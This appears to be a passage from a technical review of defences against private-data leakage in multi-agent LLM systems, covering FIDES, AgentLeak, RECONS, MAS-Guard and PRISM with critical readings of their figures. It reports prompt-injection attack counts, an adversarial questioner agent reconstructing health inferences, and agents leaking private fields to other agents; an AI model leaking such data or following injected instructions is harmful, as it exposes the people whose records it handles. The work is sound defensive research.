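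A filter can catch a value split over several messages only if it reads them together. *CAMP* (2026) proposes cumulative masking over a whole conversation and lists four masking systems, including Presidio, that work on one turn at a time. The filter should group messages by recipient, because two senders may each supply half of the secret. It should leave out the sender's private history, because the guard model that Wen and colleagues tested treated that history as evidence that sharing was acceptable.

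Longer windows quickly increase how much the filter has to read. If an LLM rereads everything sent so far each time it checks a new message, it reads 820 messages in total over a 40-message workflow, instead of 40. A window of five messages reduces the total to 190, but misses a secret whose parts are further apart. Even when the filter detects a split secret, it can block only the last part, because the recipient already has the others. Joining numbers from unrelated messages can also create false matches.

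Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, give a theoretical reason not to rely on a separate limit for each agent. In their model, each agent in a chain has its own secret and passes its output to the next. They measure leakage as mutual information, which is how much an output reduces uncertainty about a secret. If each of N agents leaks at most ε about its own secret, their bound on what the final output leaks about all the secrets is (2^N − 1)ε. For five agents, the bound is 31ε, and the first agent accounts for 16ε of it.

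This is an upper bound, so real systems may leak less, but Asif and Amiri report that leakage grew with chain length in their experiments. The bound somewhat supports placing the strictest filter close to the database.

### Can harmless facts add up to a secret?

Even a filter that reads each message correctly can miss a secret that no single message contains. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with three agents. One can match customer numbers to names, another has their purchase records, and the third has insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that a customer named John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and can infer that he is worried about his heart.

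The researchers built 119 scenarios of this kind, with sensitive facts and harmless ones that could be worked out only from several agents' answers. They gave the questioner, a Qwen3-32B model, a correct plan for whom to ask and what to ask for. The agents holding the data could answer or refuse. Each cell gives the percentage of sensitive inferences that failed, followed by the percentage of harmless ones that succeeded:

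| Information and method used by the answering agents | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Also the past queries | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also an estimate of what the questioner knows | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
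| Past queries, with several votes by one agent | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Shared history, with votes by all agents | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

When Qwen3-32B had only its own data, it allowed 68.9% of both the sensitive and the harmless inferences, so it did not usefully distinguish between them. Many of the failures were probably the questioner's mistakes.

Adding past queries helped GPT-5 considerably but made Qwen3-32B slightly worse. A longer window evidently does little for a model that doesn't work out what the pieces mean together. The benefit of sharing history between agents is hard to isolate because the method that shared it also used voting, and one vote was enough to block an answer. For Qwen3-32B, voting by a single agent stopped more sensitive inferences than shared voting did, but it also stopped more harmless ones.

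Ogundoyin and Ikram, by contrast, found no confirmed case of such reconstruction in their corpus. Patil and colleagues had split the data so that the secret could be worked out, and their questioner was trying to do so. Ogundoyin and Ikram examined traces of agents doing assigned tasks, with no questioner trying to work out a secret. In addition, many of their protected values were identifiers such as SSNs, which nobody can deduce from a person's job or purchases.

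The two results are therefore compatible. Patil and colleagues describe their setup as approximating an upper bound on leakage, and the setup doesn't show how often the opportunity for leakage arises. The risk seems low when a hospital's own agents exchange routine bookings, but it is much more serious when an outside agent can put its own questions to several agents that hold data about the same people.

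### Labelling data by origin

With information-flow control, software labels data when a tool reads it and keeps the label on everything the model writes from that data, so it doesn't need to recognise a secret in the text. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, uses one label for who may read the data and another for whether its source is trusted.

Labels combine by fixed rules. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. A text based on any untrusted source is untrusted. The software can't tell which parts of the input a model used, so it gives the model's output the combined label of everything the model has read. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels. It can require trusted input for consequential actions, such as payments, and block a message if any recipient isn't on the list of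 permitted readers.

In the hospital, only clinical agents would be able to read John Smith's notes. If the records agent has read them, the software blocks its message to the scheduling agent, whether the message mentions antiretrovirals, paraphrases the treatment or contains an encoded copy. Unfortunately, it also blocks a message with only his name and phone number.

FIDES reduces this problem by labelling fields separately. It can store a restricted field in a variable, so the model sees the variable's name but not its content. The agent can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, and the agent's other messages keep their less restrictive label. If the agent needs a fact from the field, a separate LLM with no tools can read it and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy can allow a yes-or-no answer because it carries only one bit, although many such answers could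 together reveal more.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated environments and 36 attack tasks. Using GPT-4o, they counted 152 successful prompt injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies enforced. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three against FIDES, but the researchers rejected these after inspecting them. They give reasons for such corrections, for example that the software had blocked the action or that the policy permitted it. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, not that no attack had any effect.

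The price was a large number of lost tasks, even without an attack. These are the percentages of user tasks that GPT-4o completed, with a simple average of the four environments:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent, labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
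| FIDES, no policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

FIDES completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. It lost about 24 of those points even with its policies switched off, largely because GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Both models are old, so current ones may lose fewer tasks. Other losses were intended, such as banking tasks that told the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file.

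The test measured attacks through untrusted text, and FIDES created variables only for untrusted data, so the test doesn't show how many bookings a hospital would lose by hiding confidential fields. The labels also have to be right from the start. If someone types a diagnosis into a field that every agent may read, the software will let the diagnosis through.

FIDES controls data that passes directly into a message or tool call, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the records agent books an HIV clinic after reading the notes, the choice of clinic reveals the diagnosis. Labels also don't solve the problem that Patil and colleagues studied, because a text that combines two facts labelled as readable by everyone gets the same label.

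## The filters tested on messages between agents

Most of the results so far come from résumés, essays, chatbot conversations and payment requests, but two studies tested detectors on messages between agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues built the AgentLeak benchmark to measure what agents leak and through which channel. Ogundoyin and Ikram then used AgentLeak's scenarios to test RECONS, their filter that takes each message's recipient into account.

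### What AgentLeak counts as a leak

AgentLeak has 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario gives the agents a task and a set of private fields, typically 29, of which the task needs about three. Two experts rated how necessary each field was, and the benchmark allows agents to share a field only if both considered it at least probably required. Any other private field that appears in a message counts as a leak, even though the recipient belongs to the same system. El Yagoubi and colleagues treat this as sharing more than necessary, whether or not an outsider has seen the data.

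They ran five models in a coordinator-and-worker arrangement and collected 4,979 traces, which are records of what the agents wrote. Newer models have since replaced all five. The leak rates of 68.8% for messages between agents and 27.2% for final outputs are averages, and the models differed widely:

| Model | Messages between agents | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.1% | 3.3% |
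| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 17.2% |
| Mistral Large | 96.2% | 47.5% |

How often a model leaks information in its final outputs doesn't reliably predict how often it does so in messages to other agents. GPT-4o leaked less than half as often as GPT-4o-mini in final outputs, but slightly more often in messages.

In 2,076 traces, the final output was clean but a message or the shared memory contained a leak. These were 41.7% of all traces, but only 68.9% of traces leaked at all, so checking only the output would miss about 60% of the traces with leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues understate this when they conclude that such a check misses 41.7% of violations, because they include traces without any leak in the total.

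Attacks made little difference in AgentLeak's main data, where messages leaked data in 69.3% of traces without an attack, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attacks, the rate was only 28 to 35%. AgentLeak attributes the gap to the attacks in the main data, but they can't explain it, because the rate there was 69.3% even without them. Some other difference between the tests must have doubled the rate, so AgentLeak gives no reliable estimate for ordinary traffic.

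### What each detection tier found

AgentLeak looks for leaks in three tiers. The first searches for canaries, or planted markers. The second uses patterns for SSNs, payment cards and diagnosis codes. The third is an LLM judge, Qwen-2.5-7B, which scores how closely a text matches a private field in meaning and reports a leak above 0.72. On 1,000 labelled pieces of text, the tiers performed as follows:

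| Tiers used | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 100% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Markers and patterns | 98.9% | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| LLM judge | 94.1% | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three | 95.2% | 93.4% | 4.8% |

El Yagoubi and colleagues label the first row "regex only", but that tier searches only for planted markers, so 8% isn't a fair estimate of what regex can do. The second row is closer to a real pattern filter. Its 18% is still very low, mainly because the patterns cover so few kinds of data.

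The last two rows are inconsistent. If any tier can report a leak on its own, adding tiers can't remove false alarms, so the full pipeline can't have a lower false-positive rate than the judge alone. Elsewhere, the researchers give the judge's rate as 4.8%, so the 6.2% may be a mistake.

In the agents' traces, the researchers credit each leak to the first tier that finds it. Markers account for 18 leaks, patterns for 24 and the judge for 184. These add up to 226, but more than 3,400 traces leaked, so the breakdown can cover only a small part of the data.

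The researchers describe the 184 as rephrased information, such as "Patient is being treated for diabetes" in place of a diagnosis code. But under their rules, a name or salary copied word for word would also be left for the judge to catch, since neither of the first two tiers checks for it. Some of the 82% could therefore be exact copies, which a search for values on record would catch without an LLM.

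Ogundoyin and Ikram's results support this. Their version of the first tier searches for the exact private value as well as for patterns. It confirmed disclosures in 57.5% of 122,220 checks, and only 29.9% needed the judge. Their test also covered tool results, which software had filled with exact values, so the first tier would probably confirm a smaller share in written messages.

### What redaction cost

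El Yagoubi and colleagues also built a prototype that masked private fields in messages and shared memory unless the scenario allowed them. On 120 scenarios, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. The agents' task success fell by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.2), from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the lost tasks required agents to share data legitimately. The prototype apparently used the scenario's list of private fields, so a filter that has to recognise them in free text would probably miss more.

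In a separate analysis of 50 scenarios, the researchers prevented agents from sharing any sensitive data, and the success rate dropped to between 35% and 65%. Ogundoyin and Ikram write in one place that AgentLeak's redaction lowered the success rate by 4.7 points, and in another that it lowered it by 30 to 65 points. The larger figure most likely comes from mistaking the remaining success rate for the loss. El Yagoubi and colleagues don't give the normal success rate for those 50 scenarios. If it was 78.6%, as in the other test, the loss was about 14 to 44 points.

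The two results therefore don't conflict. Masking did little harm when the filter let through the fields the task required, but a lot when it blocked everything sensitive.

### Where secrets go when there are more agents

Ogundoyin and Ikram kept the 485 AgentLeak scenarios in which at least two agents with different roles coordinate. They ran each one with Qwen3-32B in six arrangements of between two and ten agents. The share of scenarios with any leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. But the share in which a secret reached an added agent rose from zero, when no agents had been added, to between 34% and 52%.

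The main argument for a filter that considers the recipient is that a message may be acceptable between two agents but become a violation when the system forwards it to a third.

The software that connects the agents affects the leak rate even more. With the same model and scenarios, the leak rate per recorded event was 43.4% in AutoGen, a conversation framework, and 0.3% in Google's Agent Development Kit. A rate measured in one framework may therefore not apply to another.

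When one agent asked another to confirm a particular value, the private value leaked in 25.9% of turns, compared with at most 2.7% for any other kind of turn. If the answer is simply "yes, that is correct", a filter that reads only the answer will find nothing to mask, so it needs to read at least the question as well.

### Recall by type of value and channel

The RECONS detector has three tiers. The first combines rules with NER, the second uses GLiNER to find further types of entity, and the third is an LLM judge, Mistral-Small-24B. Ogundoyin and Ikram developed it on 80 scenarios and set aside the other 405 for the final test. Before tuning, the first two tiers had this recall on the development scenarios:

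| Class of value | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Value-dependent, such as names | 731 of 860 | 85.0% |
| Format-dependent, such as account numbers | 1,023 of 1,571 | 65.1% |
| Contextual, such as diagnoses in prose | 299 of 831 | 36.0% |
| All | 2,053 of 3,262 | 62.9% |

Values with a fixed format were harder to find than names, partly because the detector lacked a rule for local phone numbers. It found only 19.6% of them until the researchers added a pattern for their format, which raised recall to 99.3%. That figure is probably optimistic, because they measured it on the same scenarios they had used to find the problem, but the fault was easy to fix.

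Tuning the patterns raised recall on all format-dependent values to 73.0% and overall recall to 66.7%. Both increases correspond to about 124 more values found, so almost all of the gain came from format-dependent values, and none came from diagnoses described in prose.

The channel also had a large effect. These are the recall figures for format-dependent values alone, again before tuning:

| Channel | Recall |
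|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 85.3% |
| Logs | 83.7% |
| Files and other saved output | 79.3% |
| Final output | 73.7% |
| Tool results | 71.6% |
| Writes to shared memory | 40.5% |
| Tool arguments | 39.2% |

This is encouraging for filtering messages, but the same detector missed more than half of these values in memory writes and tool arguments. Those channels put a value in its own field, without a surrounding sentence. NER models rely on surrounding words, as de Bourcy and colleagues found when they removed the words that introduced a phone number. A developer can partly make up for this by using the field's name. If a field is called `ssn`, the filter can mask its content without recognising the number.

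False alarms were common. By an automatic count, only 15.7% of detections overlapped the private value that the researchers were tracking in each scenario. This figure understates precision because detections of other private fields counted as wrong. The researchers inspected 40 of the detections counted as wrong and found that 35% contained sensitive content. If the same share holds for the rest, precision would be about 45%, though the sample is so small that it could be from about 34% to 58%.

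Many of the remaining errors involved field labels or agents' own names, such as "A1". The tuning fixed these kinds of error, but Ogundoyin and Ikram give no precision figure for the tuned detector.

### The judge's threshold

The judge gives each text a score from 0 to 1. Ogundoyin and Ikram chose its threshold on the 299 labelled texts described at the start, of which 32 were leaks. Their rates correspond to these counts:

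| Threshold | Leaks caught, of 32 | False alarms, of 267 | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35–0.60 | 30 | 3 | 90.9% | 0.923 |
| 0.61–0.70 | 29 | 3 | 90.6% | 0.906 |
| 0.71–0.80 | 26 | 3 | 89.7% | 0.853 |
| 0.81–0.85 | 25 | 3 | 89.3% | 0.833 |
| 0.86–0.90 | 24 | 2 | 92.3% | 0.828 |
| 0.91–0.95 | 20 | 1 | 95.2% | 0.755 |

The chosen threshold was 0.50. Any value in the first row would have given the same result, because no text scored between 0.35 and 0.60. Raising the threshold to AgentLeak's 0.72 would have missed four more leaks and prevented no false alarms.

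Lowering the threshold of AgentLeak's own judge from 0.72 to 0.60, by contrast, raised recall from 92.6% to 97.2% but also raised the false-positive rate from 4.8% to 12.4%. A score of 0.60 evidently means different things from different models, so a developer who changes the judge has to choose the threshold again.

The researchers also tried the judge on 60 texts from the development scenarios. It flagged 39 of the 40 disclosures and none of the 20 harmless texts. With so few harmless texts, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 14%.

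### Why most contextual values still got through

In the final test, 55.7% of the contextual values that RECONS should have protected were still exposed. The filter's judge catches 39 of 40 disclosures, so the filter should have stopped nearly all contextual leaks.

The 36.0% recall partly explains this, but it covers only the rules and NER. Alone, they would have left up to 64% of contextual values exposed, so the judge seems to have protected only about eight percentage points more. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different scenarios, but it is far below what one would expect from 39 of 40.

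One reason is that the judge checked final outputs, messages, logs, and the prose in memory and files, but not tool arguments or tool results. Another is that the researchers picked the 40 disclosures deliberately, including some that the earlier tiers had already caught, and didn't present the result as an estimate for all traffic. In the threshold test, the judge also had a known private value to compare each text with.

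Adjusting the threshold probably wouldn't help much, since lowering it from 0.50 to 0.35 made no difference on the labelled texts. The more realistic figure for how many diagnoses a filter like this lets through is 55.7%.

### Detect, decide, transform

RECONS handles each message in three steps. It detects private values and assigns each to one of the three classes. It then decides whether the recipient may have each value, using a list of the fields that each agent is entitled to. Finally, it transforms the forbidden values:

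- **Format-dependent values** go through format-preserving encryption, which turns a number into a different one of the same kind. Anyone with the key can recover the original.
- **Names and addresses** get a made-up replacement, which is always the same for the same original.
- **Contextual values** go to a language model for rewriting. The judge checks the result, and after three failures the filter removes the text.

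The retries never helped in a check of 35 contextual values. The first rewrite passed for 27 of them, and all three rewrites failed for the other eight. A developer could therefore probably skip the second and third rewrites to avoid the delay.

On the test message, the recipient rule should give different results from blanket redaction, which removes every private value it detects:

| Part of the message | Blanket redaction | RECONS |
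|---|---|---|
| John Smith | Removed | Kept |
| SSN 123-45-6789 | Number removed | Replaced by another number |
| 555-0123 | Removed | Kept |
| The second sentence | Removed if detected | Rewritten or removed if detected |

The scheduling agent can't book anything under blanket redaction, but with RECONS it receives the name and phone number. If the records agent sent the same message to the agent of John Smith's doctor, RECONS would redact nothing, provided that the doctor's agent was entitled to those fields under the list.

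Encrypting the SSN as another nine-digit number creates a new risk, because the result looks real and the scheduling agent might save it in the patient's record. A placeholder such as REDACTED would show that something is missing. Encryption is useful when a later agent has the key and needs the original, but the scheduling agent has no use for the SSN, so removing it would be safer.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also tried a stricter rule, which withheld a value if the recipient had any route to an agent that shouldn't have it. This blocked 14 of 17 legitimate disclosures, because agents often have such a route without using it. In the hospital, the rule could withhold John Smith's name from the scheduling agent just because that agent can write to a billing agent. The researchers dropped the rule, and RECONS can instead check the name again if the scheduling agent forwards it.

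### How RECONS compared with other filters

The final test covered the 405 remaining scenarios in all six arrangements, with 34,884 appearances of private values. In 34,581 of them, the filter should have protected the value. In the other 303, the recipient was entitled to it. Residual leakage is the share of the first group that remained exposed:

| Filter | Residual leakage | Authorised disclosures kept |
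|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

The 0.0% in the first row must be a mistake or a placeholder, since a system without a filter doesn't remove authorised values. The other rows make sense. Presidio left similar shares of forbidden and authorised values in place, as expected of a filter that can't tell them apart. Presidio keeps an authorised value only when it fails to detect the value.

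RECONS exposed slightly more than blanket redaction did. Of its 10,116 failures, 9,657 (95.5%) were values that the detector never flagged. In another 452 cases, RECONS detected the value but couldn't identify the recipient, so it used a general list of permitted fields. The other seven involved text that RECONS had transformed, and six of those were statements such as "no criminal history". Better rules about recipients would therefore have removed very little of the remaining leakage.

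Even in messages between agents, where the detector worked well, about a quarter of the forbidden values got through. Residual leakage was 25.2% with RECONS and 25.7% with blanket redaction.

### How strong is the evidence for the recipient rule?

The gap between 94.1% and 20.5% is based on 303 disclosures from only 10 of the 405 scenarios. Each scenario appears in six arrangements, so many of the 303 are near repeats. Ogundoyin and Ikram acknowledge that the figures are therefore not precise estimates. In the 395 scenarios without authorised values, residual leakage was almost the same with RECONS (28.0%) and blanket redaction (28.4%).

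Authorised values made up less than 1% of the private values in the test. In the John Smith message, the scheduling agent is allowed to have the name and the phone number, two of the four parts in the table above. A hospital would probably have far more legitimate disclosures than this test did, so an accurate recipient rule would be more valuable there and errors in it more damaging.

A simpler version of the filter used one list of permitted fields for each scenario, regardless of who was receiving the message. It kept all the authorised disclosures and had a residual leakage of 29.81%. Most of the advantage over blanket redaction therefore came from having any list of permitted fields, rather than from checking the recipient.

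Checking the recipient prevented about 194 more leaks but lost about 18 authorised disclosures. That is worthwhile unless losing an authorised value does more than about 11 times as much harm as a leak. The ratio could be very different in a system where many fields are permitted for some agents and forbidden for others, as in a hospital, but this test had too few such cases to show whether it is.

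The filter and the scoring also shared a detector. The scoring used the correct values, so it could still count an account number that the filter had missed. It was less reliable for contextual values, because RECONS accepts a rewrite only if the judge rates it safe, and the same judge then scores the result. If the judge misses a phrase that reveals an illness, the leak passes the filter and doesn't count as a failure. The small number of failures after transformation is therefore weak evidence that the rewrites were safe.

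The tests mostly did not count damage to harmless text. The second column of the comparison covers only private values that the recipient is allowed to have, so it would not show if a filter had masked an agent's name or an order number. Ogundoyin and Ikram also had texts scored for how well they preserved the original meaning. Blanket redaction scored 99.3%, which is hard to believe of a method that removes every detected value, and RECONS scored 83.5%. The researchers reasonably decline to treat these scores as a measure of usefulness.

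They didn't measure whether agents completed their tasks. El Yagoubi and colleagues did, but their leak rates don't take into account which agent received the message. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, argues that a complete evaluation has to cover internal messages, usefulness and rules about recipients, and notes that few evaluations cover more than two or three such dimensions.

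Both studies used only English scenarios with mostly artificial data. The rules and NER would probably have lower recall on names and identity numbers in other languages, as did the detectors that Hsu and Berlin tested.

### The search for reconstructed secrets

Ogundoyin and Ikram's search for secrets that someone could work out from harmless text covered single channels, pairs of channels and what two agents knew between them. The judge flagged some cases, and the researchers inspected every one:

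| Where the evidence came from | Cases checked | Flagged by the judge | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 2,954 | 22 | 0 |
| Two channels | 3,195 | 25 | 0 |
| Two agents | 172,949 | 503 | 0 |

In 443 of the 503 flagged pairs of agents, there was no sign of the true value, and in the other 60, one agent already had it word for word. The judge flagged only 0.3% of all cases, but every flag was a false positive because there were no reconstructed secrets to find. An automatic filter for such secrets would have interrupted these agents 550 times for no benefit.

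Manual checks of flagged cases can't reveal reconstructions that the judge missed. The result also covers only pairs of agents, while the example from Patil and colleagues needed three agents.

### Newer models and other defences

Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated the test of added agents with newer models. GPT-5-mini passed a secret to an added agent in 57 to 66% of scenarios, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in only 9 to 12%. In the seven-agent hierarchy, Gemini never passed on an SSN, phone number, email address or account number, but it disclosed criminal history in 63.6% of cases and internal notes in 36.4%. A regex filter would therefore catch almost nothing in Gemini's messages, and most of the leaks that mattered would remain.

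*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) tested a combined defence on still newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.3. For each agent, a developer writes a charter that sets out its role, the types of content it may not send or receive, and its permitted or forbidden topics. The scheduling agent's charter, for example, could forbid identity numbers as a type and medical treatment as a topic. Ordinary code checks each message's route and format, and an LLM, Gemma 4, checks its meaning.

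The defence can allow a message, send feedback to the agent, ask the user to confirm, or block the message. If the checks disagree, the strictest decision applies. None of these actions masks part of a message, so the records agent itself would have to rewrite the John Smith request. Rewriting may work well when the feedback identifies the problem, but it requires another model call.

MAS-Guard reduced successful attacks across six benchmarks by 71.5 to 86.3%, depending on the agents' model. One of the benchmarks was AgentLeak, and others tested attacks that planted instructions or tried to slow the agent down. The result supports combining fixed rules with an LLM, but it doesn't measure how many private values the combination would catch.

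It may be possible to stop a credential leak while the model is still writing, as *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) does. When a model copies a long key, each next character becomes almost certain, so the entropy of its predictions drops. PRISM combines this drop with 15 other signals, such as text that looks like a key, and can halt the model before it finishes the secret. It needs the model's probabilities for each word, which not every hosted model provides.

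Without a defence, secrets leaked in 71.2% of 2,000 tasks run by four agents in sequence. A span tagger, which labels stretches of text as NER does, cut this to 15.0%, and PRISM cut it to zero. As in AgentLeak, pressure from an attacker made little difference. The leak rate was between 70.1% and 73.5% at all three levels of pressure. Tapwal and colleagues count a leak only when a secret appears in the last agent's output, so these rates don't show how often secrets passed between the earlier agents.

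PRISM's reported recall is 71.2%, which is hard to reconcile with zero leaks. The same share of tasks leaked without a defence, so the researchers may have counted every task as one that PRISM should flag.

As a backup, PRISM searches for known secrets without storing them in readable form. It keeps a hash, a code that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, for every eight-character stretch of each secret, and compares these with hashes of the output. This suits long random keys but would protect a hospital's list of SSNs poorly, because there are at most a billion nine-digit numbers, so anyone who stole the hashes could try them all.
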